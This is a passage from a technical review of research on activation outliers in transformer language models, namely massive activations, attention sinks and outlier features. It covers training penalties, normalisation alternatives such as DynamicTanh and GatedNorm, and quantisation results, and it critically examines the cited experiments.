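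A 1.5B FOG-max model completed 8-bit training on 420 billion tokens without diverging. An 8B version matched the Llama design's loss and trained 35 to 40% faster, but that run covered only 20 billion tokens. The 1.5B results are better evidence about quality because those models trained for long enough to score well on tests.

Outliers could also serve as an early warning of divergence. In one failed run, kurtosis in the queries, keys and values began to rise abnormally after about 3 billion tokens, but the loss did not clearly diverge until about 15 billion. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also found that larger models trained for longer before failing. The Llama design diverged after 0.7 billion tokens at 390M parameters and after 6.6 billion at 8B, so a short trial of a large model could make an unstable design look stable.

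### Penalising large values during training

Developers can also leave the architecture and optimiser alone and add a penalty for large activations to the loss. An early version, *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024), penalises the kurtosis of a layer's outputs. Liang and colleagues penalise size directly in TWEO:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + 0.01 \times \text{average of } \left(\frac{|A|}{3}\right)^4$$

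The average covers every value $A$ in the residual stream after each block. Because of the fourth power, the penalty is tiny for ordinary values and very large for extreme ones. In a model of width 1,024 processing 1,024 tokens, a single value of 1,000 that persisted through every layer would add about 118 to a loss that is normally around 3. A coordinate with a value of 10 on every token would add only about 0.001. The penalty should therefore eliminate massive activations but leave moderate outlier features in place. This fits the goal of Liang and colleagues, who consider values of around 10 harmless.

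The results below are for models trained in 16 bits. The language models' largest values may be an exception, because the paper doesn't make clear which format they occurred in.

| Model | Quality, ordinary | Quality, with penalty | Largest value, ordinary | Largest value, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 (perplexity, lower is better)** | | | | |
| 124M | 20.04 | 18.68 | 823 | 17 |
| 350M | 16.77 | 15.18 | 24,563 | 19 |
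| 774M | 14.78 | 13.79 | 32,361 | 18 |
| 1.6B | 13.84 | 12.39 | 32,889 | 19 |
| **Image models (accuracy in %, higher is better)** | | | | |
| Swin-T, 28M | 81.2 | 81.4 | 1,556 | 22 |
| Swin-S, 50M | 82.7 | 82.8 | 6,402 | 22 |
| Swin-B, 88M | 83.5 | 83.4 | 4,824 | 23 |
| ViT-S, 22M | 79.8 | 79.6 | 328 | 36 |
| ViT-B, 87M | 81.3 | 81.3 | 1,579 | 38 |

The 7 to 10% improvement in language perplexity looks too good. It is larger than the improvement from the gate in the 15B Qwen model, even though the penalty gives the model no new ability. The most likely explanation is that the ordinary models trained badly. The paper appears to mark the 350M and 774M baselines as having collapsed and to report their best scores from before the collapse. It gives no 16-bit baselines for its 3B and 7B models, and some figures in its text don't match its tables. For instance, it gives the perplexity of the 1.6B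 model trained in FP8 with the penalty as 13.01 in one place and 12.58 in another.

The image results are more believable because the ordinary models trained normally. The penalty changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less in all five models. However, when Meta's DINOv3 team penalised outlier features in a much larger image model, quality fell. The difference might come from the model's size, the kind of outlier or the form of the penalty.

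A model could in principle satisfy this penalty and keep its outliers by shrinking the whole residual stream. After a hundredfold reduction, a value of 2,000 would become 20, but the normalisation layers would undo the shrinking before each block. Compression tests suggest that the penalty instead made the values much more equal in size. Liang and colleagues quantised both weights and activations to 8 bits, using a single scale for each set, the method most sensitive to outliers. This raised the perplexity of the 1.6B model with the penalty only from 12.39 to 13.09, while the ordinary model's rose from 13.84 to 1,873.

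## Can each kind of outlier be removed on its own?

Developers can train a language model that has attention sinks but no massive activations, and no one has yet measured a drawback to doing so. The evidence that they can remove sinks and keep massive activations is weaker. Most of it comes from the 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, who traced how massive activations turn into sinks in trained models, then trained 40 variants of a 7-billion-parameter model to find out what sinks and massive activations each depend on. They did not measure outlier features, which persist in released models whose designers changed the attention layers to avoid sinks.

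### How a massive activation becomes a sink

In Llama 2 7B, an early block adds extreme values and a late one cancels them. The six other Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues list all show this pattern. In Qwen3 8B, for example, the 14th of 72 blocks adds the values, and the 70th and 72nd cancel them. The blocks in between contribute values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which one feed-forward block produces the values and no later block adds to them.

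These feed-forward blocks multiply two linear functions of their input together. In the block that creates massive activations, both functions respond to nearly the same direction $s$, so the output in an affected coordinate $k$ is roughly

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the token's normalised vector, $\theta$ is its angle to $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. At a width of 4,096, a random vector has a cosine of about 0.016 with $s$, which makes the output about $\lambda_k$. A cosine of 0.5 makes the output 1,024 times larger. All the affected coordinates share almost the same $s$, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

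Almost any word reaches that direction when it is the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same matrix to it in every text, and training can shape that matrix to turn the token's vector towards $s$. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items produce massive activations in first position, but they rarely do so in other positions. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

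Normalisation then removes most of the differences between such tokens. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two with values of 2,000 and 1,000 and the rest about 0.2. RMSNorm turns these into 57, 29 and 0.006. Any other token with large values in the same proportions comes out almost identical, so a head computes nearly the same key for it in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than any other key, and the token becomes a sink.

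### Removing massive activations and keeping sinks

The baseline for the training experiments is a Llama-style model with 32 layers. The text of the paper says it was trained on 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion. Sun and colleagues count a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 30% of its attention on average. They report a perplexity of 10.1 for the baseline, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.31.

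The first changes are to normalisation and the feed-forward blocks. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large value in one cannot shrink the others.

| Design, 7B parameters | Largest value | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| **Normalisation** | | | |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, but with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
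| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| **Feed-forward block** | | | |
| Older two-layer design (GeLU) | 3,369 | 69.3% | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| Replaced by more attention layers | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |

All three changes to normalisation reduced the largest value by at least 86%, left sinks in at least 42% of heads, and did not worsen perplexity. The feed-forward design mattered less. Massive activations formed even without feed-forward blocks, though they built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

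The first normalisation result is less decisive than it looks, because a value of 520 can have nearly the same effect as one of 3,818. If the token's other coordinates are about 1 in size, RMSNorm turns 3,818 into 64.0 and 520 into 63.5, so the normalised vector is nearly constant either way. Sun and colleagues don't report the typical size of the other coordinates, so this model's sinks may still depend on massive activations, only smaller ones. The other two designs are better evidence. DynamicTanh doesn't divide a vector by its overall size, so the mechanism described above cannot operate, yet the model had more sinks than the baseline and still used the first token as its sink.

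Qiu and colleagues trained a smaller model in which DynamicTanh did much worse than RMSNorm. The learning rate for their baseline was 14 times higher than the one Sun and colleagues used, and the lower rate may have favoured DynamicTanh.

An independent experiment by Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, separates the two phenomena in another way. It tests their explanation that massive activations keep the first token's gradients small during training. Attention weights determine where those gradients go. If $a_{ts}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the output of the head for token $t$, then the gradient at the value vector of $s$ is

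$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_{t\geq s} a_{ts}\,g_t$$

A sink has a large weight in every term of this sum, so gradients accumulate there. In six models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, the gradient reaching the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients that flow back through the value vectors. This shrank the massive activations, but the attention sinks remained. The same happened in a control version that changed only the gradients, not the forward pass. That control is especially useful because the finished model contains no new component that could serve the same function as the massive activations.

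McClendon and colleagues object that this explanation accounts only for a minimum size of massive activations, not for why they would stop growing or shrink. One of Sun and colleagues' runs supports the objection. Doubling the training tokens raised the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 63.3%. That increase should have sent more gradient to the sink tokens, but the largest value fell by half.

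When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activation from forming in a finished Llama 3 8B, the model lost all its first-token sinks. This is compatible with the results above, because that model had already learned to build sinks out of massive activations, whereas a model that trains without them can learn another way. Even in ordinary models, massive activations and sinks are fairly loosely connected. Across six such models, layer-to-layer changes in the size of the first token's vector had a correlation of only 0.58 with changes in the share of heads using that token as a sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention models in which sinks survived their intervention.

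By contrast, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) interprets its results as a sign that massive activations have a function. The researchers gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected part of the residual stream for the final answer. The models rebuilt the first-token outlier inside it, and a penalty that encouraged sparse values there made the outlier larger. This shows that ordinary training strongly favours massive activations, but the experiment can't show that a model would do worse without them, because every model in the comparison had them.

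### Removing sinks and keeping massive activations

Sun and colleagues had two ideas about what sinks depend on. The first was that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key well apart from the other keys. Giving each head fewer dimensions reduced sinks, but it also reduced massive activations and made the model worse.

| Dimensions per head | Number of heads | Largest value | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
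|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (baseline) | 32 | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 32 | 32 | 829 | 27.9% | 10.5 |
| 8 | 32 | 291 | 4.1% | 11.3 |
| 32 | 128 | 1,916 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 8 | 512 | 1,205 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 256 | 16 | 3,429 | 52.1% | 10.1 |

When the number of heads stays at 32, shrinking each head also reduces total attention capacity, which explains part of the loss in quality. The last three rows keep the total at 4,096 dimensions, as in the baseline. Models with very small heads still had few sinks and still predicted worse. But a head with 8 dimensions has less capacity for everything it does, not just for forming sinks, so the loss in quality can't be attributed to the missing sinks.

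The second idea was that heads use sinks to ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. To test it, Sun and colleagues changed which positions in a text counted towards the training loss. A model scored only on later positions gets no direct reward for predicting from short contexts.

| Positions that counted in training | Largest value | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 5,411 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
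| 1 to 1,024 | 4,442 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 42,365 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 7,193 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 30,634 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

These are the only runs in which most sinks disappeared and massive activations remained at full size. They appear to support the idea about short contexts, but Sun and colleagues always measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens. The models in the last four rows were not trained to predict at such early positions, so their attention there is weak evidence of how they behave at position 3,000, where a sink might still be useful. Massive activations ten times the usual size would also be surprising in a model with few sinks, given the mechanism that the same study describes. Repeating the measurement on texts of 4,096 tokens would show whether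 the sinks had disappeared.

Perplexity isn't strictly comparable across these rows either, because longer texts give a model more context and are easier to predict.

### Training settings

Ordinary training settings also affected the two phenomena differently. In the table, $\beta_2$ controls how slowly Adam updates its running average of squared gradients.

| Change from the baseline | Largest value | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
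|---|---|---|---|
| None (learning rate 0.0003, $\beta_2=0.95$) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 1,447 | 18.6% | 11.8 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 2,251 | 31.8% | 10.7 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 3,773 | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 2,723 | 39.2% | 10.2 |
| Learning rate not lowered during training | 2,870 | 56.8% | 10.7 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| $\beta_2=0.9$ | 2,832 | 49.0% | 10.1 |
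| $\beta_2=0.999$ | 1,855 | 20.9% | 10.7 |
| 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

Without weight decay, the largest value more than tripled and sinks became less common. With twice as much training, the largest value fell and sinks became more common. Sun and colleagues suggest that a high share of sinks indicates that training is going well. That fits most of these runs, but the run with a constant learning rate had more sinks than the baseline and worse perplexity. They describe that setting as favourable, which its perplexity doesn't support.

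### How small a loss could these runs detect?

Sun and colleagues conclude that a developer can suppress either phenomenon alone without measurable harm to language modelling. Their results support this, but the measurements are coarse. They trained each design once, gave no margin of error and rounded perplexity to one decimal place. Two models that both score 10.1 could differ by up to 1% in perplexity, or 0.01 in loss.

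Variation between runs adds to the uncertainty. Three of the 40 variants had gates with the same values for every input, which add nothing to what the finished model can compute. Their perplexities were 10.1, 10.1 and 10.2. A difference of 0.1 therefore probably means very little, and the study could have missed a 1 or 2% increase in perplexity. The extra RMSNorm could also have hidden an increase, since its perplexity of 9.8 suggests that it helped training in some other way. Perplexity was the only measure of quality, so a problem like the one clipped softmax caused in fine-tuned BERT would not have appeared.

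Only output gates with a separate value for each coordinate or each head removed both phenomena without worsening perplexity. In Kim and colleagues' gated Pythia-410M, sinks also weakened and the largest value fell from 17,536 to 378. Heads with 8 dimensions came close to removing both, but at a perplexity of 11.3. Sun and colleagues did not combine a change to normalisation with training on late positions, which might have removed both without a gate.

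### What remains in released models

Measurements of released models show that a model with a low maximum can still have outlier features. Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through four models and averaged the absolute value of each coordinate over all tokens, layers and texts. Sorting the coordinates by this average makes outlier features easy to spot.

| Model | Change to attention | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier features |
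|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | Yes | Yes, above 1,000 | Yes, including coordinate 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Output gate | Weak | None prominent (peak 38.5) | Yes, coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | Learned term in the softmax | None on real tokens (disputed) | None on real tokens (disputed) | Yes |

The first two models were developed by different companies, but both have no mechanism to prevent attention sinks and contain all three kinds of outlier. In DeepSeek-V3, the beginning-of-sequence token has a different activation pattern from the other tokens, as we would expect if massive activations and outlier features are separate.

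Qwen3-Next's peak of 38.5 is low but may still be an outlier, because a value's effect on a normalisation layer depends on its size relative to the rest of its vector. In a vector of 2,048 coordinates where the others are about 0.5, a single value of 38.5 would halve the size of all the others after RMSNorm. Qiu and colleagues don't report the typical size of the other coordinates in Qwen3-Next, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. Gated models can also have much larger outlier features. The same researchers trained a 24.6-billion-parameter model with gated attention in which coordinate 304 was persistently large and the peak was 1,960.

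The GPT-OSS result is disputed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both massive activations and first-token sinks in the 20-billion-parameter version, with the sinks strongest in the middle layers. The sinks appeared and disappeared from layer to layer, probably because GPT-OSS alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers that can attend only to nearby tokens. Qiu and colleagues averaged attention over all layers, which would make such a pattern fainter. But averaging would not hide a very large activation so easily, and they report none on real tokens. The two studies may therefore have used different versions of the model or different opening tokens.

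Massive activations disappeared in Gu and colleagues' small model, which had an extra key with its value fixed at zero. This casts doubt on Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-OSS still needs massive activations because its learned softmax term has no value vector and so can't add a constant to a head's output.

### Which outliers the attention fixes test

Researchers can test whether a model needs sinks and massive activations by giving it another way to control its heads, such as gates, softmax constants or extra keys. Outlier features usually survive these changes, as in Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, so the same experiments don't test whether a model needs them. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with linear attention, which has no softmax, and it formed no massive activations but still had outlier features.

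Outlier features can also disappear by themselves, as they largely did when Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax.

Sun and colleagues' changes to normalisation come closer to a test, because they alter the step through which an outlier feature would affect the other coordinates. But Sun and colleagues recorded only the largest value in each model, so a coordinate with a value of 50 on every token would have gone unnoticed in all 40 variants, including the one whose largest value was 92. Averaging each coordinate over tokens in those models, as Qiu and colleagues did for the released models, would show whether any of them also lacks outlier features.

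## What happens when outliers are suppressed and nothing replaces them?

Suppressing outliers without replacing them made models worse in the study that tests this most directly, though some of the differences were too small to rule out chance and one was very large. Qiu and colleagues' 2026 study of attention and residual sinks trained two-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens each and kept the parameter count equal across designs. When nothing replaced the outliers, the loss rose by between 0.006 and about 0.25, and one model failed to train. Adding gates removed most of the extra loss wherever they tried it. They concluded that training depends on a function outliers perform. That conclusion is probably too strong, because other groups have matched their baselines with models in which outliers can't perform most of that function.

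### How an outlier could control the other values

According to the outlier-driven rescaling hypothesis, a model could control the strength of the signal a block reads by adjusting one very large coordinate, because RMSNorm shrinks all the other coordinates as that one grows. An attention sink could have a similar effect through softmax. If a sink with a near-zero value vector takes 90% of a head's attention, the head's output is about a tenth of what it would be without the sink.

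An appendix to the paper derives an upper limit on the size of the normalised vector. Let $r$ be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole vector, $\gamma_{\max}$ the largest learned scale in the normalisation layer, and $q$ the outlier coordinate's own scale as a fraction of $\gamma_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{rms}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big) \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+q^2r^2}$$

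In the earlier example, with one coordinate at 100 and 1,023 at 1, $r$ is about 0.95. If $\gamma_{\max}$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.004, the output's root mean square can't exceed about 0.30. Raising $r$ to 0.99 lowers the limit to 0.14. But if $q$ is 1, the limit stays at 1 however large the outlier becomes, because the outlier's contribution offsets what the other coordinates lose. The whole output therefore shrinks only if the same coordinate has both a large outlier and a small learned scale.

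Qiu and colleagues found this combination in their 24.6-billion-parameter model, where coordinate 304 was the outlier and its learned scale fell as low as 0.004. Where the scale is that small, almost none of the outlier reaches the next block, which is good evidence that the outlier isn't there to carry content.

The suppression is weaker evidence that the rescaling is useful, because training would also tend to shrink the outlier before it enters the next block if the outlier were an unwanted by-product of Adam. The suppression is also not always so strong. In a model that McClendon and colleagues trained themselves, the learned scale on a massive activation's coordinate fell from about 1.0 to 0.69, about as low as the scales of other coordinates of similar size. With a scale of 0.69, the outlier in the example would still enter the next block at about 21, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary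 coordinates.

The idea also has a precedent in image generation. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work that traced extreme values in StyleGAN to normalisation and found that these values set the scale of the other signals. StyleGAN's developers reproduced this effect without normalisation by making the network's weights depend on its input.

### Three ways to suppress outliers

Qiu and colleagues first clipped the outliers, reducing any value beyond a threshold to that threshold, and left the normalisation layers in place.

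Their next change made large values harder to produce. The feed-forward block in most current language models, called SwiGLU, multiplies two functions of its input:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(W_{\text{up}}x \odot \mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big)$$

The swish function, $\mathrm{swish}(z)=z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, is close to $z$ when $z$ is large, so the product of the two terms can grow with the square of the input. If both terms are 50, the product is 2,500. An older design called GLU uses a plain sigmoid instead of swish. The sigmoid can't exceed 1, so the product in this example is no more than 50.

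The most drastic change replaced every normalisation layer with DynamicTanh:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single learned number for the layer, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, as in LayerNorm. With $\alpha=0.5$, a coordinate of 1 becomes 0.46 whether the largest coordinate in the vector is 1 or 1,000. Outliers therefore cannot rescale the other coordinates in these layers.

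| Change to the 2B model | Change in loss | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 1,000 | +0.006 | +0.6% |
| Clipping at 100 | Diverged | – |
| GLU instead of SwiGLU | +0.011 | +1.1% |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | about +0.25 | about +29% |

The paper gives the last difference as 0.259, but the two losses it lists differ by 0.252.

None of the changes that left normalisation in place produced a trained model without outliers. The ordinary model's largest value was about 6,000 at the end of training, and GLU reduced it only to 1,300. Clipping at 1,000 still allows a very large outlier. Vectors in these models have 2,048 coordinates. If all but one are about 1 in size, an outlier of 1,000 makes RMSNorm divide the whole vector by about 22, compared with about 133 for an outlier of 6,000 and 2.4 for one of 100. These runs therefore show the effect of reducing the outliers'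 influence without eliminating it.

### PreAffine and GatedNorm

The same researchers then tried to keep the rescaling while reducing the outliers. Their first design, PreAffine, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before normalisation:

$$\mathrm{PreAffineRMSNorm}(x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda_1\odot x)$$

An outlier feature occupies the same coordinate on nearly every token, so the vector $\lambda_1$ can enlarge that coordinate just before the division. In one model, an entry of $\lambda_1$ reached 7.19, so a value of 14 in the residual stream has about the same effect on the divisor as a value of 100 would without the multiplier.

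PreAffine lowered the largest value from 2,800 to 640 and the loss by 0.003. The starting value was 2,800 instead of 6,000, probably because this model already had gated attention. The design mostly moves the outlier. If all the normalisation layers shared the same $\lambda_1$, the model would be equivalent to an ordinary one with each coordinate of the residual stream divided by its entry in $\lambda_1$ and the matrices that write to the stream adjusted to match. Giving each layer its own vector adds some flexibility. So PreAffine shows that the large value doesn't have to be in the residual stream, but not that the model can do without it.

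Their second design, GatedNorm, adds a gate after every normalisation layer:

$$y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x),\qquad y' = y\odot\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)$$

The two matrices pass the vector through a bottleneck of, for example, 16 numbers, which keeps the gate small. The gate can shrink all the coordinates at once, as an outlier would, or only some of them. With the gate, the largest value fell to 430, and the loss was again slightly lower. GatedNorm adds 3.7 million parameters to the 2B model, which is about 0.2% of the total, though the paper reports about 2%. The gate increased running time by about 5%.

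In the 24.6B model with GatedNorm, the learned scale furthest from 1 was 0.73, compared with 0.004 in the same design without GatedNorm. With PreAffine, the scale on the coordinate that $\lambda_1$ enlarged fell to 0.06, so the model still shrank the large value after using it. These results fit the hypothesis well, since a model that no longer uses an outlier for rescaling has no large value to shrink afterwards.

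An explicit way to rescale vectors doesn't automatically make training stable, because the form of the gate matters. Qiu and colleagues tried replacing the gate's sigmoid with tanh, SiLU (also called swish) or no function at all. With these replacements, gates with a separate multiplier for each coordinate produced unstable outliers, and gates with a single multiplier for the whole vector made training diverge.

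### Do gates cancel the earlier penalties?

If GLU and DynamicTanh do worse because they limit rescaling, a gate should help them more than it helps the ordinary design. Qiu and colleagues found that it did. GLU did worse than SwiGLU by 0.011 without GatedNorm, but did better by no more than 0.003 with it.

The effect on DynamicTanh was much larger. With gated attention, the model could train at the baseline's learning rate of 0.0043, though it did best at 0.002. Adding a low-rank gate like GatedNorm's after each DynamicTanh layer then narrowed the loss gap to the RMSNorm model from 0.084 to 0.018, which still leaves perplexity about 1.8% higher.

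These interactions are the paper's best evidence for outlier-driven rescaling, because a gate that improved every model in general would have lowered the loss of both designs by similar amounts. But the gate might also repair some other defect. DynamicTanh flattens large inputs, and a learned multiplication after it restores some flexibility even if a lack of rescaling wasn't the problem. Testing a gate that is the same for every token would help separate the two explanations, because it can't adjust the size of each vector to its context.

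Qiu and colleagues also suggest that activation functions that readily produce outliers, such as squared ReLU, may work well partly because they make rescaling easier. If so, these functions should have a smaller advantage in models with GatedNorm, which would be simple to check.

### Benchmarks for larger models

The two substitutes also worked in two larger mixture-of-experts models, one with 7.4 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and one with 24.6 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Like Qwen3-Next, both models used ordinary attention in a quarter of their layers and linear attention in the rest. Every version, including the baseline, had gated attention, so the comparison mainly concerns outlier features. The table gives average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability. SmoothQuant rescales coordinates before compression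 to shift part of the difficulty to the weights.

| Design | 7B, 16-bit | 24B, 16-bit | 24B, W4A4 | 24B, W4A4 with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 41.7 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| + PreAffine | 42.9 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| + GatedNorm | 43.1 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 |

GatedNorm raised the 24B model's average score by 2.1 points at full precision. Nearly 40% of that gain came from one competition mathematics test, where the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7. The average gain on the other ten tests was 1.4 points.

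In W4A4 with SmoothQuant, the GatedNorm model led the baseline by 2.3 points, but most of that lead existed before compression. Compression cost it 1.2 points and the baseline 1.5. GatedNorm had a clearer advantage on a multilingual version of school maths problems, where it lost 3 to 4 points and the baseline about 7. (The paper says that the other designs lost nearly 10 points on this test, but its own scores show losses of 6.7 to 8.9.)

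PreAffine lost the most when quantised, 2.8 points, even though the largest value in its residual stream was about half the baseline's. Qiu and colleagues explain that PreAffine moves outliers elsewhere and still relies on them. The largest value in the stream is therefore a poor guide to how much quantisation will hurt a model, since large values can reappear just before a block's matrices multiply the vector.

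During training, the baseline's outliers rose quickly and then declined along with the learning rate. With PreAffine they surged in the first tenth of training and soon faded, perhaps because the model relied on them until the entries of $\lambda_1$ had grown. With GatedNorm they never surged. This suggests that models form outliers early when they have no easier way to rescale. However, every model in this comparison either kept its outliers or had a substitute for them, and nobody repeated the clipping, GLU or DynamicTanh runs at this scale.

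### Are the small penalties real?

Qiu and colleagues report no repeated seeds for the 2B models, so the spread between identical runs is unknown. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) allows a rough estimate because it reports three seeds for each design. Final loss varied by about 0.01 between seeds for ordinary GPT-2-style models with 64 million parameters, on all but the smallest dataset, and by 0.003 for a small Llama-style model. Longer runs of larger models may vary less. Even so, the 0.003 fall in loss with PreAffine and the 0.006 rise with clipping could easily be chance. The 0.011 rise with GLU is a little more likely to be real, partly because earlier work also found GLU slightly worse than SwiGLU.

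The run with clipping at 100 may have failed because clipping removed a function that the model needed, or because it disturbed training in a way that has little to do with that function. In its usual form, clipping passes no gradient back through a value beyond the limit, so the weights that produced the value get no signal from it. Clipping also changes the direction of the vector, because it shrinks one coordinate without changing the others.

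Results from gentler methods point towards the second explanation. The TWEO penalty greatly reduced the largest values in image models with little effect on accuracy. However, those models were small, and the method targets massive activations. The clipping result may also mainly reflect massive activations, because the ordinary 2B model had no gate to prevent them and its peak of 6,000 could well have been on a single token.

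A useful control would be to train a model with GatedNorm and clip it at 100. This limit would still affect some values, since the model's peak without clipping was 430. If the model trained normally, clipping itself would be unlikely to explain the failure without the gate.

### Why did DynamicTanh do so badly?

The penalty of 0.25 is far too large to be chance, but it conflicts directly with the paper that introduced DynamicTanh, *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That paper reports almost no difference in training loss for LLaMA models of four sizes, each trained on 200 billion tokens.

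| LLaMA model | Starting value of $\alpha$ (attention / elsewhere) | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DynamicTanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 13B | 0.6 / 0.15 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| 34B | 0.2 / 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70B | 0.2 / 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Average scores on 15 language tests were identical to three decimal places at every size. A 7B model with DynamicTanh also matched its baseline in the 2026 experiments by Sun and colleagues.

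Tuning is one likely reason for the conflict. Zhu and colleagues chose the starting values of $\alpha$ in the table by training each model on 30 billion tokens. Tuning the starting value improved language models substantially, while image and speech models mostly did well with 0.5. They also added a learned multiplier after the embeddings. Qiu and colleagues searched over learning rates after DynamicTanh failed at the baseline's rate. If they left $\alpha$ at its default and didn't add the multiplier, that could account for much of the 0.25.

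The learning rate may matter in another way, because outliers might be most useful when training steps are large. Sun and colleagues used a much lower rate than the Qwen baseline. This explanation would fit Qiu's ICML talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, which describes rescaling as crucial for stabilising optimisation. But Qiu and colleagues still found the large penalty at the best of their lower rates, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation unless their lowest rate was still too high.

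Verma found that DynamicTanh raised the loss substantially as well. With 64 million parameters and 118 million training tokens, the loss rose from 3.63 to 4.31, and with 3.78 billion parameters it was 27.9% higher than the baseline's. DynamicTanh improved the small model when it was trained on only a million tokens, because it kept the model from memorising the text. These runs lasted 5,000 steps and used fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about 60 in the 2B Qwen experiments, so they are weak evidence about fully trained models.

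Verma attributes the effects to saturation, where inputs are so large that tanh is almost flat and gives nearly the same output for all of them. This explains why DynamicTanh limits memorising, but not why it does worse with more text, because the share of inputs that were saturated fell from 49% on a million tokens to 23% on 118 million, where it did worse.

Another of Verma's findings may bear more directly on the Qwen result. Two of six Llama-style models with DynamicTanh never improved on their starting loss, while none of the GPT-2-style models failed this way. When Verma replaced SwiGLU with a gated block based on GELU, a similar activation function, all three seeds trained normally. The 2B Qwen models also use SwiGLU, but so do the LLaMA models that Zhu and colleagues trained successfully, so SwiGLU alone can't cause the problem.

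*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that another replacement for normalisation, a different S-shaped function that also treats coordinates separately, beats both LayerNorm and RMSNorm on images, speech and DNA. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) argues that DynamicTanh is not guaranteed to be stable at scale, and ties the range of the tanh to statistics of each token's vector. Depending on which statistics it uses, this could let an outlier influence the other coordinates again.

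### The conflict with the Outlier Protected block

The Outlier Protected block is a second counterexample. Like DynamicTanh, it removes the usual normalisation before each block. It matched the baseline's loss when He and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 90 billion tokens. That is about 75 tokens per parameter, slightly more than in the Qwen runs, so short training can't explain the difference.

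The Outlier Protected block also limits attention scores and scales down every update. DynamicTanh limits the size of each coordinate that a block reads, but doesn't fix the overall size of the queries and keys or scale down the updates. He and colleagues found that training became unstable without limits on attention scores. In the Qwen experiments, gating attention allowed DynamicTanh to train at the higher learning rate. Both results suggest that the problems caused by removing normalisation arise in attention, although a gate acts on a head's output and doesn't limit its scores.

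DynamicTanh also discards differences between large inputs, which the Outlier Protected block keeps. With $\alpha=0.5$, it maps inputs of 10 and 20 both to almost exactly 1. Nobody seems to have tested whether this loss matters for language models of normal size.

He et al. also used lower learning rates, 0.001 at 1.2 billion parameters and 0.0003 at 7 billion, compared with 0.0043 for the Qwen baseline. They took their settings from the ordinary model, so careful tuning of the new design can't explain the match.

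Comparing the Outlier Protected block, DynamicTanh with tuned $\alpha$, and RMSNorm on the same data, each at several learning rates, could distinguish between these explanations.

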